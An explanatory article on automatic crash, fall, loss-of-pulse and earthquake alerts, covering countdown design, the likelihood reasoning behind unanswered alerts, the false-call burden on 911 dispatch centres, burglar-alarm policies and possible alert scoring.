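Apple's crash warning lasts 40 seconds. During the first 10 seconds, the owner can dismiss the alert or slide a control to call for help at once. If the owner does neither, the device whoops loudly throughout a 30-second countdown. A phone also vibrates and flashes its lights, while a watch taps hard on the wrist.

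The recorded message in the call that follows gives the coordinates and a search radius. It repeats every five seconds, more quietly after the first time so that people at the scene can talk to the dispatcher. Apple asks owners who don't need help to stay on the line and explain.

Press reports from the first winter give shorter times. According to Apple's guide for watchOS 9, the watch software of 2022, the automatic call came 20 seconds after the alert. An older version of Apple's support page divides those 20 seconds into a 10-second alert and a 10-second countdown. The Colorado Sun reported a 20-second window in December 2022, although Fox Business implied that Apple introduced the split after its team visited Summit County, Colorado, in January 2023. Apple told The New York Times that owners had 10 seconds to cancel, which probably counts only the final countdown.

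The longer countdown appears in Apple's guide for watchOS 11, so Apple probably made the change between those two versions. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 still gives 20 seconds. That is probably out of date, because the support page, the newer watch guide and Apple's December 2025 notice, *Safety Features & Privacy*, all give 40.

Fall detection takes longer, with a 30-second countdown that starts after about a minute of stillness. According to the notice, it now turns on automatically for people aged 55 and over, and for younger adults only during workouts. A 30-year-old who records a day's skiing as a workout may therefore have fall detection on when a harmless tumble is most likely.

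### Waiting until the car has stopped

A driver who has just had a collision may still be rolling, or may be steering towards the hard shoulder. An alert at that moment could cause a second accident. In *Crash Detection on Mobile Device*, Apple's engineers describe a way to delay the alert until the car has stopped:

1. The phone starts counting when its GPS speed is below about 3 mph (5 km/h).
2. It shows the alert once the count reaches 30 seconds.
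3. If the speed rises above 5 mph (8 km/h), the count goes back to zero.
4. If the phone has not shown the alert after 60 seconds, it applies a looser test, such as whether 8 of 12 GPS samples were slow or missing.
5. If the owner keeps driving at normal speed, the alert expires and the phone never calls.

These figures are examples, and they aren't all consistent. Another timeline in the filing puts the alert only 15 seconds after the crash. If phones on sale waited for 30 seconds of stillness, the automatic call would come at least 70 seconds after the car stopped.

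The last step, checking for stillness, can prevent false alarms on the road. Someone who hits a pothole and drives on for several miles is probably fine, and never gets the alert. The check is much less useful at an amusement park or ski resort, because a coaster train waiting outside the station or a skier at the bottom of a run is as still as a wrecked car. The looser test also counts missing GPS samples as evidence of stillness, which makes sense for a car in a tunnel, but a phone under a station roof could be missing samples too.

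### Silence as evidence

An unanswered alert is evidence of an emergency only to the extent that badly hurt people are less likely to answer than unhurt people. To add this to the earlier example of the road and the slope, suppose that 90% of badly hurt people fail to answer in either place. Only 5% of unhurt drivers fail to answer, because the phone is usually within earshot, but 60% of unhurt skiers do. These figures, like the earlier ones, are made up.

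The likelihood ratio of silence is then 90 ÷ 5 = 18 on the road, but only 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5 on the slope.

| Per million hours | On the road | On the slope |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts before the countdown | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| False alerts before the countdown | 10 | 1,000 |
| True alerts that nobody answers | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| False alerts that nobody answers | 0.5 | 600 |
| Share true before the countdown | about 17% | about 0.2% |
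| Share true among unanswered alerts | about 78% | about 0.3% |

On the road, the countdown prevents enough false calls that a call that still goes through is probably real, when it would otherwise probably be false. On the slope, preventing 400 false calls is useful, but the other 600 still reach dispatchers, who have little more reason to believe a call than they would without the countdown.

The 10% of badly hurt people who do answer are missed only if they don't ask for help. Some might dismiss the alert because they are confused or don't yet realise how badly they are hurt.

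When a skier doesn't answer an alert, the chance of a real emergency is still below 1%, the threshold for calling for help if a missed emergency does 100 times as much harm as a false call. It would reach 1% only if the share of unhurt skiers who don't answer fell from 60% to about 18%.

Prompting the same person again may not help much, because the reasons for missing one prompt often apply to the next. If the owner can't hear a phone in a padded pocket during the first 10 seconds, it won't be much easier to hear during the next 30, or when a dispatcher calls back. Multiplying the odds of a real emergency by 1.5 for each unanswered prompt would wrongly treat these related misses as independent evidence.

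### Why skiers miss the warning

*Her Phone Said She Had Crashed and Couldn't Get Up* (Bossick, 2023) describes how the new iPhone of Natalie Smith, a ski instructor at Sun Valley, Idaho, detected five crashes during an afternoon of skiing bumps, although she never fell. Smith was wearing a helmet and had the phone in a leg pocket. She heard none of its warnings and missed calls and texts from the sheriff's office. On the chairlift she noticed the phone ringing, but she waited until the top to answer because she didn't want to drop it in the snow. The caller was her 15-year-old daughter, and the family was already planning a rescue.

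Officials elsewhere describe the same problem. Dave Rossi, the communications director in Summit County, Colorado, told Fox Business that skiers had their phones "tucked away in ski pants, and puffy coats". In Summit County, Utah, dispatch supervisor Suzie Butterfield told KPCW that most people whose devices sent fall alerts did not realise they had contacted 911. The Livermore Fire District reports that responders have often tracked down unharmed people who did not know their device had raised an alarm.

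A watch is on the wrist, but a glove and a jacket sleeve may cover it. When someone has both devices, Apple shows the control for the emergency call only on the watch, so a skier who pulls out the phone won't find it there. Brett Loeb, who runs the dispatch centre in Pitkin County, Colorado, suggested to The New York Times that some skiers feel the vibration but ignore it because they don't want to answer their phones while they are having fun.

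None of this shows what share of unhurt skiers miss the warning. Dispatchers hear only about alerts that nobody cancelled, so they can't count the skiers who cancelled in time. Apple could estimate the share because, according to its filing, devices may send back users' responses to alerts if their owners consent.

### Letting movement cancel the call

Under Rossi's proposal, continued movement would cancel the call even if the skier noticed nothing. Smith's phone, for example, kept moving up and down a mountain after each supposed crash.

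Apple's fall detection already works similarly, but the December 2025 notice includes no such rule for crashes. Some dispatchers can make the check themselves. Robin Stellers, who directs emergency communications in Blaine County, where Sun Valley is, told Bossick that her staff can see whether a device's owner seems to be mobile if the owner has signed up for a service called RapidSOS.

Suppose half of the unhurt skiers who miss the warning start skiing again before the countdown ends, while only 2% of badly hurt skiers move in a way that the phone classifies as skiing. Cancelling the call for everyone who moves would reduce the false calls in the example from 600 to 300 per million hours, but would also block 0.04 true calls. If a missed emergency is 1,000 times as bad as a false call, the rule prevents as much harm as 300 false calls would cause and adds as much as about 36 would.

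Some of those blocked calls would matter little, such as when a ski patroller is already pulling the injured skier down the hill on a sled. The more worrying case is someone with a head injury who skis on and collapses later. After a car crash, the software would need to look for sustained travel rather than any movement, because an injured person may crawl out of the wreck.

### Google's loss-of-pulse detector

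Google has published more than Apple about how often one of its emergency features calls for help by mistake. The feature, on the Pixel Watch, detects when the wearer's pulse stops, as in cardiac arrest. *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes its development and testing.

The watch shines light into the skin and measures how much returns, which varies as blood pulses through the wrist. Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, explain that an event must pass three checks before the watch prompts the wearer:

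1. The pulse signal drops suddenly while the wrist is still.
2. A machine-learning model estimates a high enough probability that the pulse has stopped.
3. Extra lights and sensor settings find no sign of a weak pulse.

The watch then vibrates and shows a message for about 15 seconds. A tap, a movement or a returning pulse dismisses it. Otherwise, the watch plays a loud sound and counts down for about 20 seconds. Google says the wearer then has to tap the screen to cancel the call, as moving the wrist no longer works. Google doesn't explain the difference, but it may be because a bystander could move the wearer's wrist by shaking them or starting chest compressions.

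Because researchers could not wait for enough volunteers to have a cardiac arrest, they first recorded wrist signals from patients whose doctors briefly stopped their hearts to test implanted defibrillators. They found that a tourniquet on the arm produced a similar signal, so they used tourniquets to collect most of the data on lost pulses.

In tests with this method, the system detected 67% of simulated arrests. Across two studies of everyday wear, it made one unintended emergency call in 21.67 user-years, or about 190,000 hours. Because there was only one such call, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 4 user-years to one every 850.

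The US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2025), reports that in everyday use, wearers cleared more than 98% of the prompts and the watch placed one call per 75 person-years. These figures imply that wearers get a prompt at least once every year and a half on average.

Asking the user can't make up for a poor detector. *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse* (Demirel, Akay and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of up to 97.1% for a different system, with one false detection an hour. If wearers dismissed 98% of these false alarms, the watch would still call for help by mistake about once every 50 hours, and the hourly prompts would probably make them stop wearing it long before then.

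Even at Google's rate, most calls would be false. Shah and Sunshine estimate that it would take millions of person-years of wear to record hundreds of arrests, which suggests about one arrest per 10,000 person-years, or 100 per million. Over a million person-years, the watch would detect about 67 of those 100 arrests and make about 13,300 calls, so roughly 0.5% of its calls would be for a real arrest.

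That may still be worthwhile. In the Seattle area, 20% of people survive a cardiac arrest that someone witnesses, compared with 4% for unwitnessed arrests. Shah and Sunshine calculate that turning six unwitnessed arrests into witnessed ones would save one life. If the watch did this for all 67, it would save about 11 people, or one for every 1,200 calls or so. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a bystander can start chest compressions and a watch can only call. Some of the 67 would have had a witness anyway.

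The sensitivity figure has its own weakness, because developers have mostly built such detectors from simulated or induced arrests, as van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026) note in *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*. Real cases are only beginning to appear. *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable* describes someone who went into cardiac arrest while cycling alone with a wristband on. Researchers later found in the data that the pulse signal disappeared 8 to 10 seconds before the fall, and that no movement followed. The fall and the stillness supported the diagnosis in this case, but on a ski slope they usually mean very little.

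The feature is also off by default, and Google does not intend it for people under 22 or those with a known high risk of sudden cardiac death. The latter group includes many of the people most likely to need it.

### How long the countdown should last

A longer countdown gives unhurt people more time to cancel, but it delays help for everyone who can't answer. According to Shah and Sunshine, the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7–10% for every minute without resuscitation. At that rate, Google's 35 seconds of prompts reduce the chance of survival by about 4–6%, and the 20 seconds Apple added to its crash countdown would reduce it by about 2–3%. The Colorado Sun reports that Apple designed crash detection for injuries such as major lacerations and crushed limbs. Someone bleeding from a large artery can also die within minutes, but a 20-second delay makes little difference to someone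 with a broken leg.

The example shows why one countdown may not suit both the road and the slope. Suppose a 20-second delay does 3% as much harm as missing the emergency, and a missed emergency is again 1,000 times as bad as a false call. Delaying the 1.78 unanswered true alerts per million hours then does as much harm as 53 false calls in either setting.

If the longer countdown reduces the share of unhurt skiers who don't answer from 60% to 50%, it prevents 100 false calls and is worthwhile. On the road, reducing the share from 5% to 4% prevents only 0.1 of a false call, so the delay does far more harm than good. The extra time doesn't help skiers either if they can't hear the alarm.

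Apple could use a short countdown when a phone is connected to CarPlay, which suggests the user is driving, and a longer one otherwise. Some drivers without CarPlay would then wait longer for help.

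## What false alarms cost dispatch centres

When nobody cancels the countdown, a dispatcher has to find out whether the device's owner is hurt. A reporter from The New York Times watched staff do this in Summit County, Colorado, on a busy Sunday morning in early 2023.

### One silent call

A siren sounds in the room for each incoming call. If the line is silent, staff take these steps:

1. The dispatcher asks whether anyone is there. One monitor shows where on the mountain the call came from, and another shows the phone number.
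2. If nobody speaks, the dispatcher calls back.
3. If nobody picks up, the dispatcher refers the case to a sheriff's sergeant, Mark Watson, who calls again and sends a text.
4. If Watson gets no reply, he passes the case to the ski patrol.

Dispatcher Eric Betts took a call at 9:07 a.m. from a slope at Arapahoe Basin. It ended at the second step, when a man whose watch had been calling 911 for three days picked up and said he was skiing and unharmed.

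By just before noon, 11 of the centre's 30 calls had been crash alerts. Watson had received seven referrals and forwarded four to the ski patrol. If all seven were crash alerts, callbacks had failed to reach most of the 11 owners, who had already missed the warning on their devices. Watson normally also patrolled the backcountry by snowmobile, but the calls had kept him at his desk, where he was writing a letter to Apple.

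### Time, delay and dulled attention

Only rough figures exist for staff time. Sheriff Pat Eliasen of Cook County, Minnesota, told Fox Business that his staff had spent nearly 30 hours on 155 false calls, or just under 12 minutes each. His figure is an estimate, not a logged total. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) gives a similar figure for burglar alarms, about 11 minutes of a dispatcher's time per call.

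At 12 minutes each, the 524 automated calls that Summit County received in January 2023 would have taken about 105 hours, or 3.4 hours a day. This is an estimate, because the two counties handle calls differently. A centre with four people on duty, as Summit County had that Sunday, can probably manage that workload. Cook County has one dispatcher on duty at a time, who is also responsible for the inmates in its jail.

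Officials say false calls delay other callers, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of the delay. According to The Colorado Sun, dispatchers take 911 calls in the order they arrive. Pitkin County usually has one or two operators, who may put an emergency caller on hold to answer an automated call from an iPhone.

Pitkin County was getting 15 to 20 automated calls a day. If they all came during eight hours of skiing and one operator spent 12 minutes on each, that operator would be busy with them for between 38% and 50% of that time. Someone with a real emergency would have about the same chance of calling while the operator was busy. The wait might last only seconds, since the operator can abandon a callback and a colleague may be free.

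Centres could measure the delay. King County's *911 Call Statistics* tracks how quickly 11 centres in Washington State answer. From October 2025 to September 2026, they answered around 95–98% of calls within 15 or 20 seconds. A ski county with similar records could compare answer times on days with many automated alerts and on equally busy days with few.

The four cases that Watson forwarded directly measure the work passed to responders, but only for one morning. A spokeswoman at Purgatory Resort in La Plata County, Colorado, told The Durango Herald that the problem had not affected the ski patrol at all. Responders who have to drive to an alarm also risk an accident on the way. Salt Lake City Police Department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001) reports that at least four officers in the United States and Canada had died within two years in accidents on the way to alarm calls.

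The evidence that false alarms make dispatchers less attentive is weaker. Trina Dummer, who ran the Summit County centre, told The New York Times that the automated crash calls threatened to desensitise her dispatchers. Experiments on the cry-wolf effect make this plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it with crash alerts in a working dispatch centre.

There also seems to be no documented case of anyone being harmed because a dispatcher was busy with a false crash alert. On the morning The New York Times visited, staff took a call from a 78-year-old driver who was having trouble breathing, while automatic calls from watches kept coming in. The ambulance had difficulty getting through, which the newspaper attributes to traffic.

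The lack of a documented case of harm is weak evidence that none occurred. A minute's delay may not appear in any record as a cause of death, and some centres do not record which calls come from devices. La Plata County's director, Zeta Fail, told The Durango Herald that silent and misdialled calls had risen 25% that month. She suspected crash detection but could not say how many of the calls came from devices, and the total was lower than a year earlier.

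### Accidental calls of every kind

Crash alerts add to a much larger number of accidental calls. *Oregon’s 911 system sees 40% jump in accidental calls* (Foden-Vencil, 2023) reports that the increase took place over a year. Frank Kuchta, of the state's emergency management department, tied the latest increase to Android's SOS feature, which calls for help when someone presses the power button several times. Crash detection was therefore not the main cause.

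Dispatchers in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, received more than 300 accidental alerts in one weekend in 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* (2025). The article does not give the share that came from crash detection. It also cites an estimate that connected devices and AI assistants would generate 33% of emergency calls by 2026, but there seems to be no national count to check this against.

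Police in Barrie, Ontario, received 36,539 calls to 911 in 2025, of which 17,325 (47%) were accidental, according to Barrie 360's *Nearly half of 911 calls to Barrie police last year were not emergencies* (2026). Common causes were phones in pockets, children playing with phones and the emergency call feature. In the Netherlands, about a third of calls to the emergency number 112 were unintentional, and car systems triggered many of them, according to March 2026 headlines in NL Times' *eCall*.

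Britain has better data on automatic crash calls because eCall, the emergency system built into newer cars, has both a button and an automatic trigger. According to the RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025), people made more than 85% of the calls in 2024 by pressing the button. About three-quarters of those were false alarms, compared with about a third of the automatic calls.

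Around two-thirds of eCall's automatic calls were genuine, a far higher share than among the calls from Colorado's ski slopes. An eCall unit is fixed to a car, so a skier can't set it off, and its trigger is often the airbag.

In the United States, these calls reach centres that are short of staff. *America’s 911 Workforce Is in Crisis* (International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, 2023) reports a survey of 774 people in 48 states. On average, about a quarter of posts were vacant between 2019 and 2022, and 71% of agencies used mandatory overtime to fill gaps. Among agencies that would feel understaffed even with every post filled, 84% cited rising call volumes.

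A 2025 survey by the National Emergency Number Association (NENA) and the technology company Carbyne suggests that staffing has improved slightly. According to EMS1, 74% of centres had open positions, down from 82% a year earlier, but burnout had become the main concern. The 74% is the share of centres with any vacancy, so it is not comparable with the earlier figure for vacant posts. Neither survey shows how much of the strain comes from automated alerts.

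### Checking every call or ignoring some

Dispatch centres have responded differently to automated and accidental calls. The Coeur d'Alene Press article *Smartwatches lead to flurry of 911 calls on the slopes* (2023) reports that 47 of the 183 calls to 911 in Bonner County, Idaho, over three holiday weekends that winter came from around the county's ski resort.

| Place | If nobody answers the callback | Advice to owners |
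|---|---|---|
| Summit County, Colorado | A sergeant calls and texts, then the ski patrol checks | Learn how the feature works |
| Grand County, Colorado | Dispatchers ignore silent crash calls from the slopes, usually without calling back | None reported |
| La Plata County, Colorado | Staff must follow up and may send responders | Leave it on, but know that skiing can trigger it |
| Bonner County, Idaho | Staff treat the call as an emergency until they can verify it | Consider disabling fall detection while skiing |
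| Oregon | An officer looks for the caller | Turn off automatic dialling |
| Barrie, Ontario | Staff send a text | Stay on the line and explain |

Dummer told The Colorado Sun that her centre was "not in the practice of disregarding calls". Grand County's sheriff, Brett Schroetlin, called the false alarms "problematic and time-consuming" but said they had not affected dispatch operations. His county was getting more of them than Pitkin County, but his dispatchers often screened them without calling back, which may explain much of the difference between the two counties' complaints.

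A rescue in Oregon shows why it would be dangerous to ignore automated calls everywhere. KLCC's *Smartwatch crash detection leads to rescue on steep embankment in South Eugene* (2026) reports that a watch's crash alert led firefighters to a driver trapped on a steep embankment in June 2026. Schroetlin's rule applies only to ski slopes, so it would not have blocked that alert. The two Colorado counties disagree about a rarer case, a skier who is badly hurt where nobody can see.

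The time and money needed to find that skier depend on how many of the calls are real. If 0.3% are real, about the highest share consistent with a winter of 973 calls and no emergencies, dispatchers would spend around 65 hours for each injured skier they found. Blackstone and colleagues put the cost of a police response to a burglar alarm at $75 to $160. At $160 a call, finding each injured skier would cost about $52,000.

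That would be cheap if it often saved a life. But if only one call in 10,000 is real, the total rises to 2,000 hours and $1.6 million, and a passer-by would often have phoned anyway. The winter's record is consistent with either share of real calls. Summit County's policy is easier to defend where staff have time to spare, because elsewhere those hours could keep other emergency callers waiting.

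### Who should pay

Dummer wanted Apple to run its own call centre. April Heinze of NENA told Fox Business that "it's on the device owner to be accountable for what the device does", and argued that Apple had made clear what its product included. Dummer partly agreed, telling The Colorado Sun that owners bear "a measure of responsibility".

Owners can switch the feature off before they ski, but only if they know they have it. Captain Tim Hemphill of the Bonner County sheriff's office told Coeur d'Alene Press that many owners probably did not know. It is also odd to hold owners wholly responsible for a default they never chose. Apple can change the software on every device at once, and it may have data on many more false alarms than the one or two each owner sees.

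In Britain, some eCall crash alerts already go first to a private third-party call handler, which decides whether to connect them to the public emergency service. The drawback is an extra step before a badly hurt person reaches a dispatcher.

Another option is to charge the manufacturer for each false call, as Seattle already does with burglar-alarm companies. The city's *Alarm System Monitoring* lists a fee of $115 when police arrive at a false burglar alarm, $30 if the company cancels before they get there, and $230 for a false panic or robbery alarm.

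If all 973 automated calls to Summit County from November to January were false, a fee of $115 per call would have cost Apple about $112,000. Apple could easily afford that, but similar bills from every affected county would give it more reason to fix the problem. However, a fee for false calls alone would also reward Apple for raising its detection threshold, even if the phone then missed more real crashes. Counties would need figures on missed crashes to notice this, and none are public.

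### What happened with burglar alarms

Police have had the same trouble with burglar alarms for decades. Blackstone and colleagues report that 94% to 99% of the burglar alarms American police respond to are false. In 1999, Salt Lake City's officers went to 8,213 alarms, of which 23 justified any police report. These calls made up 12% of the city's dispatched calls, and officers took 40 minutes on average to arrive.

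Salt Lake City first tried fines, with a 1994 ordinance that gave alarm owners four free false alarms and charged $100 for the fifth. False alarms fell by 16% in the first year but rose by 13% in the next, which left them only about 5% below where they started. Many owners did nothing until they were close to a fifth alarm. In 1999, the city collected $150,000 in fines, while false alarms cost the police nearly $500,000.

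In December 2000, the city switched to verified response, under which police go to a burglar alarm only after a private guard or another witness confirms something suspicious. Police still respond directly to panic and robbery alarms, which a person sets off. In the first nine months, police alarm calls fell by 90% from the same months a year earlier. The average response time for other high-priority calls dropped from five minutes to three.

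This is the closest thing to a measurement of how long false alarms keep other people waiting, though it covers police officers on the road, not dispatchers. The department was reporting on its own policy, but Blackstone and colleagues found a similar result when they compared Salt Lake City with a weighted combination of similar cities that had not adopted verified response. They estimated that the policy cut annual police alarm calls by 87%.

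Their figures for eight cities show that results vary widely:

| City | False alarms in the year before | In the second year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 16,343 | 530 | −97% |
| Salt Lake City, Utah | 9,439 | 803 | −92% |
| Burien, Washington | 1,041 | 119 | −89% |
| Dallas, Texas | 57,307 | 31,358 (first year) | −45% |
| Breckenridge, Colorado | 738 | 562 | −24% |
| Lakewood, Colorado | 7,111 | 5,979 | −16% |
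| Aurora, Colorado | 14,311 | 13,180 | −8% |
| Broomfield, Colorado | 2,508 | 2,334 | −7% |

Reductions of 7% and 97% are too far apart to treat verified response as a single remedy, and the cities' rules or enforcement probably differ. The effect lasted in Salt Lake City, where Governing reports fewer than 500 false alarms in 2011, compared with roughly 10,000 in 1998.

The table counts alarms that reach the police, so a fall in its figures does not mean fewer alarms went off. In Salt Lake City, guards now make most of the wasted trips, and alarm companies charge customers about $5 a month to cover the cost. Homes and businesses without alarms, which were 88% of the city's total, no longer subsidise the rest through their taxes.

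The policy does not seem to have led to more burglaries, though it is uncertain whether it reduced them. Blackstone and colleagues associate it with 26% fewer burglaries than they would otherwise expect. American City & County's *Salt Lake Police Cut False Alarms By 90 Percent* reports a 3% rise in the second year, which became a 1.9% fall once analysts removed misclassified thefts.

Seattle adopted a similar rule in October 2024. According to Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*, officers now respond only if there is evidence such as video, audio or an eyewitness, and a motion sensor alone is not enough. In 2023, fewer than 4% of about 13,000 alarm calls had a confirmed link to a crime. That could still be as many as 520 crimes, and police might not attend those where a sensor was the only evidence.

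Crash alerts go off automatically, like burglar alarms, but as with a panic alarm, someone may be dying. Waiting for a witness to confirm the alarm is more dangerous after a crash than after most burglaries, though verified response could work at a resort where ski patrollers are minutes away.

### Telling the dispatcher how sure the machine is

The alarm industry has developed a compromise between sending police to every alarm and waiting for a witness. The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* describes how monitoring companies should use past and current data to grade burglar alarms from 0 to 4, so that police can decide which calls to answer first. According to the trade magazine SDM, the National Sheriffs' Association has passed a resolution supporting the standard.

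No such standard seems to exist for phones and watches. The right-hand column below is an illustration of what one might look like.

| Level | Burglar alarm | Possible equivalent for a crash alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No call for service | The owner cancels |
| 1 | Call with little or no further information | A hard jolt, no answer and no sign of a car |
| 2 | Someone is confirmed or very likely to be there, with unknown intent | A hard jolt in a phone connected to a car |
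| 3 | Confirmed threat to property | A witness confirms a crash but no injuries |
| 4 | Confirmed threat to life | A witness confirms that someone is badly hurt |

Apple's patent application describes software that calculates the probability of a severe crash, but the recorded message dispatchers hear doesn't include it. In the earlier made-up example, 78% of unanswered alerts from the road were true, compared with 0.3% from the slope, yet a dispatcher would hear the same words either way. If the message included a score, Grand County could ignore level 1 alerts from ski slopes and still send help for a level 2 alert from the resort's car park.

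Copying the burglar-alarm scale exactly would be a mistake, because it combines how certain a threat is with how serious it is. An alert for an unconscious driver in a ravine, with no witness, could never rise above level 2. Sending two numbers would be better, one for the probability of a crash and one for its likely severity.

Dispatchers would also need rules for using the scores. Brandon Abley, NENA's chief technology officer, told Route Fifty that call operators may lack the knowledge or procedures to handle automated calls. Some centres are turning to AI to help with their workload. Baltimore's, for example, planned to reroute non-emergency calls automatically. But software that analyses only the audio of a silent call has no more information than a dispatcher does, so it would also need data from the device.

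Someone would also have to check the scores against what responders find. If 5% of level 1 alerts turned out to be real, ignoring them would be reckless. To check this, dispatchers would need to record which calls come from devices and how each one ends.

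## How machines can infer the setting

A graded alert is useful to a dispatcher only if the device has evidence about its setting. It can come from the place, what happened before and after, other devices or other people. Each piece of evidence that adds new information multiplies the odds of an emergency by its likelihood ratio.

### Place

Apple could store maps of amusement parks and ski areas on its phones and switch crash detection off inside them. This would stop the false calls from rides and slopes, but also the real ones. A skier who hits a tree would get no automatic call, and neither would a driver who crashes in the resort's car park, if the map includes it.

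Switching detection off amounts to setting the prior odds of a crash to zero, so no evidence can raise them. A less drastic rule would only lower the odds. Suppose the software divides them by 100 inside a resort, so that a jolt that implies odds of 1 to 5 on the road implies odds of 1 to 500 there. If the phone also has a CarPlay connection, and such a connection is 200 times as common in car crashes as in skiers' falls, the odds rise to 1 to 2.5, a probability of about 29%. With a threshold of 1%, the phone would call for help for a driver in the car park but not for a skier with the same jolt and no CarPlay connection.

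That still doesn't account for the injured skier. Dividing the prior odds by 16 is mathematically the same as requiring evidence 16 times as strong, but the source of the extra evidence matters in practice. Requiring a harder jolt would miss people hurt in softer impacts. The phone could instead look for a different sign, such as a minute without movement.

Suppose this sign follows 80% of serious injuries and 5% of harmless falls. The table applies these rates to the made-up slope from earlier and gives results per million hours. Net benefit is the harm prevented minus the harm done, measured in false calls.

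| Rule on the slope | True alerts | False alerts | Net benefit if a missed emergency is 1,000 times as bad as a false call | Net benefit if it is 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on the road | 1.98 | 1,000 | 980 | −802 |
| Further sign required | 1.58 | 50 | 1,534 | 108 |
| Switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring the further sign is the best rule in both columns. But if the sign also followed half of all harmless falls, switching detection off would be best in the last column.

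Nobody seems to have published a test of such maps for crash detection. The maps would go out of date, miss travelling fairs and depend on GPS, which may not distinguish a coaster's track from a road beside it. Apple could learn where false alarms cluster, but only by collecting more sensitive data. *Crash Detection on Mobile Device* lists GPS speed and heading, but not position, as examples of the readings that owners may share.

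### What came before

Before a rollercoaster's first drop, a rider's phone moves through a queue a few steps at a time and then climbs slowly. A skier's phone repeatedly rises several hundred metres on a lift and comes back down. Few car journeys follow either pattern, so a detector could use a record of the previous half-hour to lower its estimate of the probability of a car crash before any jolt occurs.

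No published measurement shows how much using a phone's recent movement history would help, and that history can also be misleading. If phones mistake a chairlift for a car, as one rescuer in Colorado suspected, riding the lift makes a false alarm more likely. The software would have to recognise lifts reliably before it could use them as evidence of skiing.

A phone can also use what its owner did after earlier alarms. Ski instructor Natalie Smith's phone detected five crashes in one afternoon, and she had carried on skiing after each of the first four. A jolt was therefore weak evidence of injury for her that day, and the phone could have required more evidence before raising a fifth alarm. Ignoring the fifth jolt altogether would have been dangerous, because an expert who skis bumps all afternoon can still break a leg on the last run.

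### What comes after

Whether someone gets up after a fall is better evidence of whether they need help than how hard they fell. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) gave short heat-camera clips of staged falls to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that can interpret video. The model recognised 77% of the falls when the person was still on the floor at the end of the clip, but only 62% when the person was already up. When the person got up quickly, it often described the fall as a deliberate crouch.

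This is an error if the aim is to count falls, but it matters much less if the aim is to find people who need an ambulance.

The model failed more seriously on 22 clips that began after a staged fall, with the person already on the floor. It reported none of them as a fall, because it had been instructed to look for a collapse and the clips didn't show one. In one of the staged falls, the person stayed on the floor for about 20 minutes. Junca and Junca recommend asking separately whether someone is on the floor now, and for how long.

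### Agreement among devices

Google's earthquake alerts are the best-measured case of many devices checking one another. Most Android phones take part by default, in these steps:

1. A phone that is plugged in and lying still monitors its accelerometer.
2. If the acceleration changes suddenly, as it does when seismic waves arrive, the phone sends its readings and rough location to Google.
3. Google's computers search for an earthquake whose place, time and strength would explain which phones reacted and when.
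4. If one fits well enough, the system declares an earthquake and, above an estimated magnitude of 4.5, warns people in the area.

The first step excludes phones in pockets and bags, where most everyday jolts happen. The third step works much like locating a gunshot, because the phones' reactions have to match waves spreading from a single point.

*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Android system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years and delivered alerts in 98 countries. *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (Timmer, 2025) reports that three of that study's roughly 1,300 alerts were false. At 95% confidence, the true share of false alerts was therefore between about 0.05% and 0.7%, far lower than for any other system with comparable figures.

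Thunder caused two of the three false alerts, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate caused the third. Each cause affected many phones at once. Suppose each of 100 phones has a 1% chance of a stray jolt within a few seconds. If the jolts are independent, the chance that at least 20 phones jolt together is less than one in a billion billion, but a notification that makes all 100 vibrate makes this almost certain.

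A later false alarm, outside the study's period, occurred in Brazil in the early hours of 14 February 2025. Phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro received warnings of earthquakes at sea, 55 km from Ubatuba. Seismic stations that can register tremors below magnitude 2 recorded nothing, according to Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025). Brasil de Fato (2025) reported that millions of phones received the warning and that Google had not explained it two days later.

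Sergio Fontes, who coordinates Brazil's seismographic network, suggested that Google had not calibrated the system properly for Brazil. That would fit the odds form, because strong earthquakes are rare in Brazil, so the same agreement among phones should count for less there than in Türkiye. Google immediately switched the system off across the country, according to PhoneArena's *Google's early warning system fail causes its deactivation in an entire country*. This applied the amusement-park fix to a whole country, and while the system was off, the phones could not have warned anyone of a real earthquake.

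Agreement among phones has been better at showing that the ground is shaking than at showing how badly. In *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026) examined a magnitude 6.2 earthquake off the Turkish coast in April 2025. Android's alert system detected the earthquake 5.3 seconds after it began. The area had only two seismic stations, but 560 phones within 30 km reacted. Of the people who lived where the shaking could be felt, 90% were in places that got a timely alert and 9% in places that got none. About 1% of people were in places that got an alert but had no noticeable shaking.

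Those figures are for the milder of two alerts. The stronger one takes over the screen and overrides "do not disturb". Only about 1% of the roughly 8 million people exposed to moderate or stronger shaking were in places that received the stronger alert, and it arrived 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking began. The system had estimated the magnitude slightly too low, at 6.04, which made the area for the stronger alert far too small. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, acknowledge that a single successful event makes the system look better than its overall record does.

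The same weakness had worse consequences in Türkiye's far deadlier 2023 earthquake. According to Android Authority, the system sent about 500,000 mild notices when 10 million people should have received the stronger alert.

An alert can also disturb the phones that produced it, because a phone is no longer a stationary sensor once someone picks it up. About two minutes after the 2025 earthquake, there was an aftershock that other agencies estimated at between magnitude 4.7 and 5.9. Google's system estimated 4.1, too low for an alert. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that lingering waves from the first earthquake and people handling their phones after the first warning both contributed to the low estimate.

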